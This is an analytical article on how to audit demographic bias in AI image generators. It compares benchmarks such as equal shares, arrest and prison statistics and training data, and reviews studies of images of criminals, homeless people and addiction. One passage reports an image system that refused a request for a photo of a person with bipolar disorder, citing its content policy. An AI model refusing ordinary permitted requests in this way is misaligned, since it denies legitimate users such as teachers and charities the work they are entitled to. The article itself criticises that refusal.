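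Percentages are also the wrong measure for some of these subjects. For crime, a more useful study would show people generated images of thieves and then have them judge a suspect whose race the case file leaves out. For homelessness, researchers could ask whether participants would support a shelter on their street. For families, they could ask whether a grandmother raising two boys counts as "a family" and measure how quickly participants agree.

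Each experiment would need a group that sees stereotyped images, a group that sees varied ones and a group that sees neither, with a second test at least a few days later. If the effect is as small as 0.2 standard deviations, reliably detecting it would take about 390 people per group. The experiments on generated faces whose group sizes are given above all had far fewer.

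## By what standard should the images be judged?

An audit can show that 68.4% of the criminals DALL-E 3 drew were White. Judging whether that share is too high, too low or about right requires a standard for what the images should look like, which counting can't provide.

### Measuring a bias and declaring a system unfair

Smith and colleagues criticize research on image models for often treating these two questions as one. They use "bias" to describe a pattern, such as a skew or a gap in image quality between groups. To call a system fair or unfair, an auditor also needs a target and a reason for choosing it.

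The survey then distinguishes two kinds of fairness claim. "Target fairness" measures how far the images are from an ideal, such as equal numbers of men and women. "Threshold fairness" also sets a limit on how far they may stray before the system fails. A target is enough for an exploratory audit, but a company that advertises its model as fair also needs a threshold, because otherwise it can present any reduction in the gap as success. The two can overlap in practice, and the survey lists Naik and Nushi's study as an example of both. They found that 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

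A threshold has to suit the number of images. Suppose a rule requires between 45 and 55 women in 100 pictures. A model with a 50% chance of showing a woman in each picture would fail 27% of the time. With 1,000 pictures and the same margin of five percentage points, it would fail about once in 700 audits.

Smith and colleagues also found that few researchers justify the targets they choose. Choosing either a 50–50 split or a match with labour statistics is a value judgement, and a model can meet either target while still portraying a group unfairly. For example, women could appear in half of its pictures of surgeons, but always smiling at the camera while the men operate.

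### Six possible standards

Equal shares require no statistics about the world, so an auditor testing "a criminal" needn't rely on police records, and no group becomes the typical offender. But somebody has to choose the groups. Cordero and colleagues, who made the DALL-E 3 images, used five named groups and "Other", so each would get a sixth of the pictures, including people whose race the labeller couldn't identify. Splitting "Asian" into East and South Asian would cut each group's share to a seventh.

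For prompts that could describe anyone, such as "a person" or "a family", a suitable standard is each group's share of the population, but it is hard to decide which population to use. Cordero and colleagues found that 47% of the people in the images from their 28 prompts were White. They considered this reasonably diverse for the United States, where 60–72% of people identify as White, but too White for the world, where they put the share at about 15%. Both comparisons are legitimate because a neutral prompt doesn't name a country.

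Each group's share of the people in a role gives the most accurate picture of who does a job or lives in a certain condition, which may be what someone illustrating an article about nurses wants. But these shares can result from unfair treatment. If landlords evict one group more often than others, that group's share of the homeless population rises, and images that match the new share don't show why.

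Comparing generated images with the training data helps developers locate the cause of a skew. If the images are as skewed as the data, the data need fixing. If they are more skewed, something in the model is adding to the problem. The training data are a poor moral standard, though, since nobody selected billions of web pictures for fairness. Outsiders also often can't inspect them. Seshadri and colleagues could search the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, but not those used to train CLIP, its text encoder.

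Image search is a decent minimum standard because it is probably what a user would have used instead of a generator. Bianchi and colleagues made this comparison when they found a picture of an African mansion on Google that Stable Diffusion couldn't produce, though they acknowledged that critics accuse Google's image search of amplifying bias too. A generator that does worse than search has therefore added to the problem, but one that matches it may still be biased.

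Judging images by their variety across repeated requests avoids having to decide what share each group should have. This standard requires only that a prompt not keep producing the same sort of person when it doesn't specify one. But a varied set can still be stereotyped. If half the pictures for "a terrorist" showed Black men and the other half Middle Eastern men, the set would do fairly well on racial variety.

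None of these standards works for every prompt. Population shares are a sensible choice for "a family" if the auditor names the country, and shares within the role are at least informative for "a nurse". For "a criminal", shares within the role are so hard to interpret that it's better to compare the images with the same model's images of "a person" and see what the word "criminal" changed.

### How far is one distribution from another?

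Auditors often want a single number for the gap between the images and a standard. A common choice is total variation distance:

distance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |share in the images − share in the reference|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no groups in common. It equals the share of images that would have to show someone from a different group for the set to match the reference.

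The calculation below compares DALL-E 3's images of criminals first with six equal groups and then with the crime figures that Cordero and colleagues used. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

| Group | Images | Equal shares | Difference | Crime figures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 68.4 | 16.7 | +51.7 | 69.9 | −1.5 |
| Black | 5.1 | 16.7 | −11.6 | 26.1 | −21.0 |
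| Asian | 14.3 | 16.7 | −2.4 | 2.0 | +12.3 |
| Latino | 5.1 | 16.7 | −11.6 | None given | +5.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.0 | 16.7 | −16.7 | None given | 0.0 |
| Other | 7.1 | 16.7 | −9.6 | 2.0 | +5.1 |
| **Distance** | | | **0.52** | | **0.23** |

About 52 of every 100 images would have to change for the six groups to appear equally often, but only about 23 would have to change to match the crime figures. The same images therefore look very skewed by the first standard and moderately skewed by the second.

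The table wrongly treats the missing Latino figure as zero. Police do arrest Latino people, but the crime figures include them in the racial groups, presumably most often as White. Counting the Latino people in the images as White lowers the distance from 0.23 to 0.21. With about 98 images, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.05, even if the model's underlying rates matched the crime figures perfectly.

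A bigger problem is that the distance doesn't show which groups are overrepresented and which are underrepresented. Black people make up 5.1% of the images and 26.1% of the crime figures, so they are underrepresented by 21 points. A set in which 48.6% of the criminals were Black, 47.4% were White, and the Asian and Other groups matched the crime figures would also have a distance of 0.23, but it would overrepresent Black people by 22.5 points. Most people would find that set much more objectionable, because being shown too rarely as criminals does a group little harm. For "a doctor", they would probably worry more about underrepresentation. An audit should therefore always report the difference for each group alongside the overall distance.

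### Arrests, convictions and prisoners

Cordero and colleagues used 2020 arrest data as the benchmark for race but federal prison data for gender, and this choice affects both results. Men made up 93.9% of the generated criminals, within a point of their share of federal prisoners. But women account for 27% of adult arrests in the United States, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025). If the researchers had also used arrest data for gender, they would have found that DALL-E 3 overrepresented men by about 21 points.

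Using prison figures for race would have changed that result even more. The jail and prison figures below come from *Preliminary Data Release* and *Prisoners in 2023*, both published by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice. To make the rows comparable, the distances use four groups: White, Black, Latino and everyone else.

| People counted | White | Black | Latino | Distance from DALL-E 3's criminals |
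|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in 2020, as the DALL-E 3 study used them | 69.9% | 26.1% | No separate figure | 0.23 |
| People in local jails, mid-2024 | 45% | 38% | 15% | 0.43 |
| Sentenced state and federal prisoners, end of 2023 | 31% | 33% | 23% | 0.46 |

Measured against prisoners, DALL-E 3's images are twice as far from reality as they are when measured against arrests.

Part of the difference comes from how the data are recorded. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Methodology and Data Sources* (2025) explains that FBI arrest tables divide people into racial groups that add up to 100% and record Hispanic ethnicity separately. Adding a row for Latino people would therefore count them twice. The same problem probably explains Wan and colleagues' claim that people of colour make up less than half of US prisoners. In official figures that count Latinos separately, only 31% of sentenced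 prisoners are White. The claim could be true only if most Latino prisoners were counted as White. Wan and colleagues use it to argue that Stable Diffusion exaggerated the share of dark-skinned inmates, but the exaggeration looks smaller when the images are compared with the official figures.

The three statistics also count different things. Arrest figures count events, so someone arrested three times in a year is counted three times. Convictions depend on what happens after arrest, including whether a prosecutor files charges, whether the accused pleads guilty and how good their lawyer is. Prison figures depend on sentence length as well. If courts send 100 people a year to prison for one year and another 100 for ten years, the prisons will eventually hold ten times as many people serving ten-year sentences as one-year sentences. Jail figures don't measure convictions, because 69% of the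 people in jail in mid-2024 were unconvicted.

The right standard also depends on the type of crime and the age of the offender. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) reports that White people made up 46% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes and Black people 33%. The Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention reports that 64% of arrests of under-18s in 2020 were of White people and 32% were of Black people. A picture of "a criminal" doesn't specify an offence and usually shows an adult, so it's unclear which of these figures it should match.

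The arrest figures are also out of date. The same office warns that stay-at-home orders during the pandemic probably affected which offences came to police attention in 2020. The federal government then stopped publishing arrest rates by demographic group. The Council on Criminal Justice reconstructed the rates up to 2024 and found that since 2020 they had risen 12% for Black adults and fallen 10% for White adults. OpenCrime's *Who Gets Arrested in America?*, an unofficial tabulation of FBI data, puts the 2024 shares of arrests at 65.5% White and 30.5% Black, which fits that trend.

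All of these figures partly reflect what the police do. Adult arrest rates for drug offences fell by half between 2019 and 2024, and a change in enforcement can cause such a drop even if drug use stays the same. In official 2022 survey data charted by Widra (2024), Black residents were more than twice as likely as other racial groups to be searched or arrested during a traffic stop. More searches turn up more offences, which enter the statistics that an auditor might use as the "true" share of Black offenders. Undetected crimes, including a good deal of fraud and tax evasion, are missing from these statistics.

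There is another reason not to aim for prison figures, even accurate ones. Black people make up a third of sentenced prisoners, but fewer than 1 in 100 Black Americans are sentenced prisoners. Viewers would need the second figure to judge a Black stranger sensibly, and they can't learn it from images that match the first. An auditor can still report how the images compare with arrest and prison figures, but it would be a mistake to call a model fair because it matched one of them.

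### What does "amplification" compare?

Whether a model amplifies a skew depends on whether its images are compared with society or with its training data. Suppose 75% of the people in a job are men, but men appear in 90% of the training pictures of that job and 90% of the generated ones. The generated images match the training data but overstate the share of men in the job by 15 points.

The best-known comparison of generated images with real demographics comes from Bianchi and colleagues, who tested Stable Diffusion in 2022. White people made up 99% of the software developers it depicted, compared with 56% of those in the US workforce. Women made up 100% of the flight attendants it depicted, but only a slight majority of real ones.

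The 99% figure is less certain than it looks because of how the images were labelled. The researchers used CLIP to compare each image with average White, Black and Asian faces, so everyone pictured had to go into one of those three groups. If the Asian reference faces were mostly East Asian, this method could easily have labelled an Indian developer White. The published pictures show almost no one but pale men, so the skew is surely real, but some of the 43-point gap may come from the method. The researchers also chose some of the ten occupations because they were already unbalanced, so the results don't show how much the model amplifies imbalances in general.

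Seshadri and colleagues' comparison with training data, described in the first section, led to what they call the "bias amplification paradox": a model that learns to imitate its data shouldn't exaggerate them, yet Stable Diffusion seemed to. Most of the gap disappeared once the researchers matched the training captions to the prompts. (They left out any occupation that was mostly male in one set of images and mostly female in the other.)

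Captions and prompts differed in more than explicit mentions of gender, because the same word could mean different things in each. In captions, "president" often meant the head of a company or charity, whereas the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" produced images of national leaders, often American ones.

Matching the captions reduced amplification more for some prompts than for others. For "a photo of the face of ...", amplification fell from 10.24 points to 1.11. For "a portrait photo of ...", it fell only from 17.57 to 8.72, so about half is still unexplained. The word "portrait" may bring in pictures of eminent men from the past, but this explanation is untested.

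Crime words would need at least as much care. A web picture with "prisoner" in its caption could show a prisoner of war, an actor or a museum display, while a model given "a prisoner" may draw a man in an orange jumpsuit. An auditor who compared the web pictures with the generated ones without matching captions to prompts could find amplification that mostly reflects the word's different meanings.

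### Dignity, setting and cause

None of these numerical standards catches degrading depiction, such as a set of images in which every homeless person is drunk in a doorway.

Chauhan and Foster (2025), in *Homelessness and the language of stigma*, offer a more detailed standard. They collected 5,421 sentences about homelessness, mostly from British Twitter users, and asked 25 pairs of people who had been homeless to read them. Both members of a pair rated 943 of the sentences as negative, and the researchers used these to write a checklist for people who speak or write about homelessness. The checklist covers language, so using it for pictures is an extension, but most of it carries over easily:

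| Advice about language | Question about a picture |
|---|---|
| Focus on the person, not their housing status | Is the person doing anything apart from being homeless? |
| Avoid stereotypes about hygiene, appearance and behaviour | Did the model add dirt, torn clothes or a wild beard? |
| Make clear that homelessness is much broader than sleeping rough | Do any of the images show a hostel or a friend's sofa? |
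| Don't imply that homelessness makes places unsafe | Do passers-by look frightened? |
| Check the facts before linking homelessness with drugs or alcohol | Did the model add a bottle or a needle? |
| Be careful about presenting people's ways of coping as bad behaviour | Does someone washing in a fountain look like a nuisance, or like a person without a bathroom? |

Bottles and needles in images of homeless people raise a question about cause as well as dignity. A bottle next to a man in a sleeping bag suggests that he lost his home because he drank, while an eviction letter in his hand would suggest a different cause. If a model nearly always draws the bottle, its images suggest that drinking causes homelessness, even though the prompt didn't ask for a cause. Chauhan and Foster point out that people may start using drugs or alcohol heavily to cope with being homeless, so even a realistic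 bottle may mislead viewers about which came first.

Auditors can check some of these stereotypes against data. The Centre for Homelessness Impact (2023), a British organisation that promotes evidence-based policy, commissioned a poll in which 53% of respondents thought that people affected by homelessness had a drug or alcohol dependency. In English council records, the figures were around 7% of affected households for drugs and 5% for alcohol. Some people probably don't tell the council about an addiction, so the records may be too low. But if bottles or drugs appeared in 40 out of 100 generated pictures, the records would have to miss most cases for that to be representative.

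The centre also runs a free photo library that suggests what a better set of images could contain. People with experience of homelessness helped to plan the shoots, and a photographer who had slept on the streets took most of the pictures. They include families in hostels, young people in bed-and-breakfast rooms and people staying on sofas, as an alternative to the stereotype of a middle-aged man in a doorway. The library shows what models tend to miss, but it isn't a random sample of homeless people, so it can't be used to calculate how often each scene should appear.

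### When a more respectful picture is still a stereotype

In *AI-Generated Images of Substance Use and Recovery*, Heley, Hom and Laestadius tested whether giving an AI system rules about dignity changes the images it produces. In June 2025, three researchers in different US states each gave ChatGPT-4o 14 prompts about addiction and recovery, from "an addict" to "a person with a substance use disorder". They then repeated the prompts in a customised version of ChatGPT loaded with five published guidelines for picturing drug use.

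The researchers checked each of the 84 images for six features that the guidelines advise against: drugs or drug equipment, a dark setting, a dramatic "rock bottom" scene, visible struggle, isolation with a sense of shame, and mess or chaos. An image with at least three of these counted as highly stigmatising.

| Out of 42 images each | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Highly stigmatising | 16 | 0 |
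| None of the six features | 17 | 41 |
| Someone happy or at peace | 14 | 38 |
| Two or more people | 0 | 36 |
| White central figure | 36 | 5 |
| Black central figure | 2 | 35 |
| Female central figure | 4 | 33 |

With guidelines, the pictures became far gentler, and the people in them changed almost completely. White men were the central figure in 81% of the images made without guidelines, while Black women were the central figure in 74% of those made with them. The racial skew moved to a different group but hardly shrank, as the largest group's share went from 86% to 83%.

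Across all 84 images, 41 central figures are White and 37 are Black, while 45 are men and 37 are women. These totals look balanced, even though the set consists mainly of unhappy White men and smiling Black women.

The guided pictures were less stigmatizing, but the improvement is easy to overstate. Heley and colleagues drew their six criteria from the five guidelines they uploaded, so the scores mainly show that ChatGPT can follow instructions. They didn't ask viewers whether the new pictures changed their feelings about people with addictions. The guided pictures also nearly always showed recovery as a group meeting, and the researchers worry that leaving out every sign of drug use could play down what people had been through.

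Respectful wording alone did not help. The prompt "a person with a substance use disorder" produced images as sombre as those for "an addict", including some of people in chains. Concrete instructions about what to show and avoid worked much better. Using the phrase "a person experiencing homelessness" may likewise fail to improve pictures of homelessness, although results could differ between the two subjects.

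### Is there a fair picture of "the face of a poor person"?

A model could respond fairly to the prompt "the face of a poor person", although Bianchi and colleagues are right that it can't draw such a face without making assumptions. A photographer could take a good portrait of a poor person, but the portrait wouldn't prove that the person is poor. A fair system could therefore produce the same range of faces as it would for "the face of a person", and leave out the grime and misery. An auditor could test for this by measuring the distance between the two sets of images, which should be no larger than the distance between two batches from the same prompt.

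One objection to this standard is that poverty is more common in some groups than in others, so the images would not match the actual shares. That seems a minor drawback, because viewers can't learn poverty rates from a close-up of a face. Users may have the more practical complaint that they wanted a picture that communicates poverty and got one of an ordinary woman. They may well add "ragged" and "sad" to the next prompt.

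A system has other ways to respond, and no published study seems to have compared them.

The system could refuse the request. Refusing guarantees that it won't produce a stereotype, but it also blocks a teacher or a charity with a good reason for asking, and it can be insulting. Smith and colleagues cite a system that answered a request for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder with a warning about its content policy, as if the illness itself were indecent. They call this kind of selective blocking "censorship bias". Refusal makes most sense when a picture could be mistaken for evidence about a real person, as when a police officer asks for the likely face of a burglar.

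An image generator could ask the user what the picture is for. In a chat, this is often the best response, because a leaflet about school meals and a novel set in a Victorian slum need different pictures. But asking doesn't help when a program sends 500 prompts overnight, and some users will reply with the stereotype. Too many questions would also drive people to a system that doesn't ask any.

Varying the output works well when the user sees several pictures together, because four different people on one screen show that poor people don't all look alike. It helps much less when the user receives only one picture.

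Showing no face suits a broad prompt such as "a photo of poverty", which a picture of an unpaid bill on a kitchen table could answer, but it's a poor response to a prompt that asks for a face. Having people look away can also backfire. Heley and colleagues noticed that the people in their recovery pictures rarely made eye contact with the viewer, and thought this might reinforce the idea of shame.

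For a prompt about poverty, it is probably best to ask what the user wants if they are there to answer, and otherwise to show several ordinary people in ordinary places. "The face of a criminal" calls for more caution, because viewers have more reason to fear the person they see. A fair image can show little more than an unremarkable face, without a mugshot board.

### What an audit should report

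Readers can judge an audit's standard only if the auditor discloses enough to let them try a different one. A good report would include:

1. The exact prompts, including control prompts such as "a person", and any rewritten versions that the system returned.
2. The model, the dates, the settings, and whether the auditor used an app, an API or downloaded weights.
3. The number of requests, refusals and discarded images for each prompt.
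4. The list of groups, who or what assigned the labels, the measured error rates and the number of figures that nobody could classify.
5. The standard, with a reason for choosing it. If it comes from statistics, the report should name the country, year and population, and explain what those statistics leave out.
6. The full distribution for each prompt, with the difference for every group as well as the overall distance.
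7. The distance that chance alone would produce with the same number of images.
8. The pass mark, if the audit declares a system fair or unfair, and the date on which the auditor chose it.
9. A separate count of settings, clothing, posture, activities and implied causes, broken down by group.
10. The images themselves, or a random sample of them if there are too many to publish.
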